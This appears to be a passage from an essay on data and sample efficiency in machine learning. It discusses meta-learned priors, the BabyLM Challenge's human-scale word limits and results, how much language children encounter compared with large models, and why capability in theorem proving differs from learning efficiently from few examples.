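In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found that meta-training gives a network reusable mechanisms, such as a way to count, rather than a general preference for simple rules. Training on a single well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000. If the same is true of vision, a network might be able to learn many tasks that depend on sameness with only one mechanism for comparing objects.

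The claim about English is the weakest part of the original study. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* disputes that the simulations show rapid learning of English, and a 0.5% improvement is little support for that claim. The tenfold saving is better established, but it applies to languages much like those used in meta-training. A prior helps most when the new problem resembles the ones it was designed for, as the no-free-lunch results suggest.

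### Learning language from a child's share of words

Children learn language from far less text than large models do. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that current models typically train on trillions of words. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words if a token averages three-quarters of a word. That is about 110,000 times the 100 million words that researchers often take as a human-scale amount.

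This ratio compares only amounts of language, so it leaves out most of a child's experience. Children also see, touch and act, and the people around them respond to what they say. Zador notes that a child's total sensory input is large even if very little of it is labeled. The ratio also leaves out whatever evolution contributed to the child's ability to learn language.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a network can learn from limited text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes its aim as closing the gap in data efficiency between people and machines. The competition's two standard divisions allow 10 million and 100 million words. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that the 2026 rules also limit total exposure to ten times those amounts, so a network can train on its whole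 text ten times.

Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first challenge that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-scale amount of text. This weakens any claim that networks need trillions of words to learn grammar. The review adds that the models did not yet learn in a cognitively plausible way.

One common test gives a model pairs of sentences that differ slightly, only one of which is grammatical, and counts how often the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the 2026 challenge's multilingual leaderboard was 80.75% in early May. The paper's own small model, trained only on French, scored 85.97% on a test of Quebec French. The two tests contain different sentences, so the scores do not show that French is easier to learn or that the French model is better.

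Methods inspired by children have had mixed results. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), an account by a participant, says that borrowing from how people acquire language can help, as can recombining the available text in new ways. But Edman and Fraser note in *Qwenfant* (2026) that some text like what children hear, such as speech addressed to them, has made models do worse on standard tests. Such text may suit children better than a network that has different biases and no access to the scene the words describe.

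Changes to the training task can help too. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) describes the 2025 winner among models limited to 10 million words. The model learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed as training progressed. The rules limited the amount of text but not computation, so a team could make up for scarce data by using more computation on each sentence. A data-efficient method can therefore still waste computation.

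Edman and Fraser's entry ranked first in the multilingual division when they submitted it. They used a large language model to summarise the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. They also used a larger network and changed how it read text. Together, these changes raised the score by 11 points over the baseline.

Their result shows that the quality of text matters as well as its quantity. But the large model that rewrote the text had learned from a vast amount of other text, and some of what it learned could reach the small model through its summaries and translations. The word limit does not include that earlier training, just as the duckling's 25 minutes do not include its evolution. A fair count of the data a learner needed would also include its teacher's training data.

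AI training might also borrow the idea of sensitive periods from chicks. Justin Wood, who runs the experiments with chicks and digital twins, said on Brain Inspired (*BI 173 Justin Wood*) that such periods are almost absent from AI. Learning something early and then fixing it in place might give later learning a more stable foundation, but the BabyLM results do not test this hypothesis.

### Proving theorems and learning from little

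Sample efficiency is how much performance a learner gets from a given amount of data, which is different from capability, the level it eventually reaches. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This is evidence of the systems' capability after training, but little evidence of their sample efficiency.

Learning well from few examples is not a good reason to expect a learner to do well with many, or the reverse. For example, one hypothetical learner gets 80% of answers right after 100 examples and never improves, while another needs 100,000 examples to reach 80% but gets 99% right after ten million. The first is better when only 100 examples are available, but the second is better with ten million.

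The duckling resembles the first learner and a large model the second. In his conversation with Sutton, Patel observed that all mammals can keep learning from experience and AI systems could not, but that those systems could solve hard mathematical problems that almost no animal can. AI systems have since become better at mathematics without closing the gap in learning from experience, but that gap does not mean their mathematical ability is not real.

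More data is also easier to get in mathematics than in most other subjects. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, without new examples written by people. A robot learning to handle fragile objects cannot practise so easily, and a model of a language with few written texts may have no more data to collect. A prior that reduced the examples needed by nine-tenths would help far more in those cases than in one where another billion examples are easy to get.
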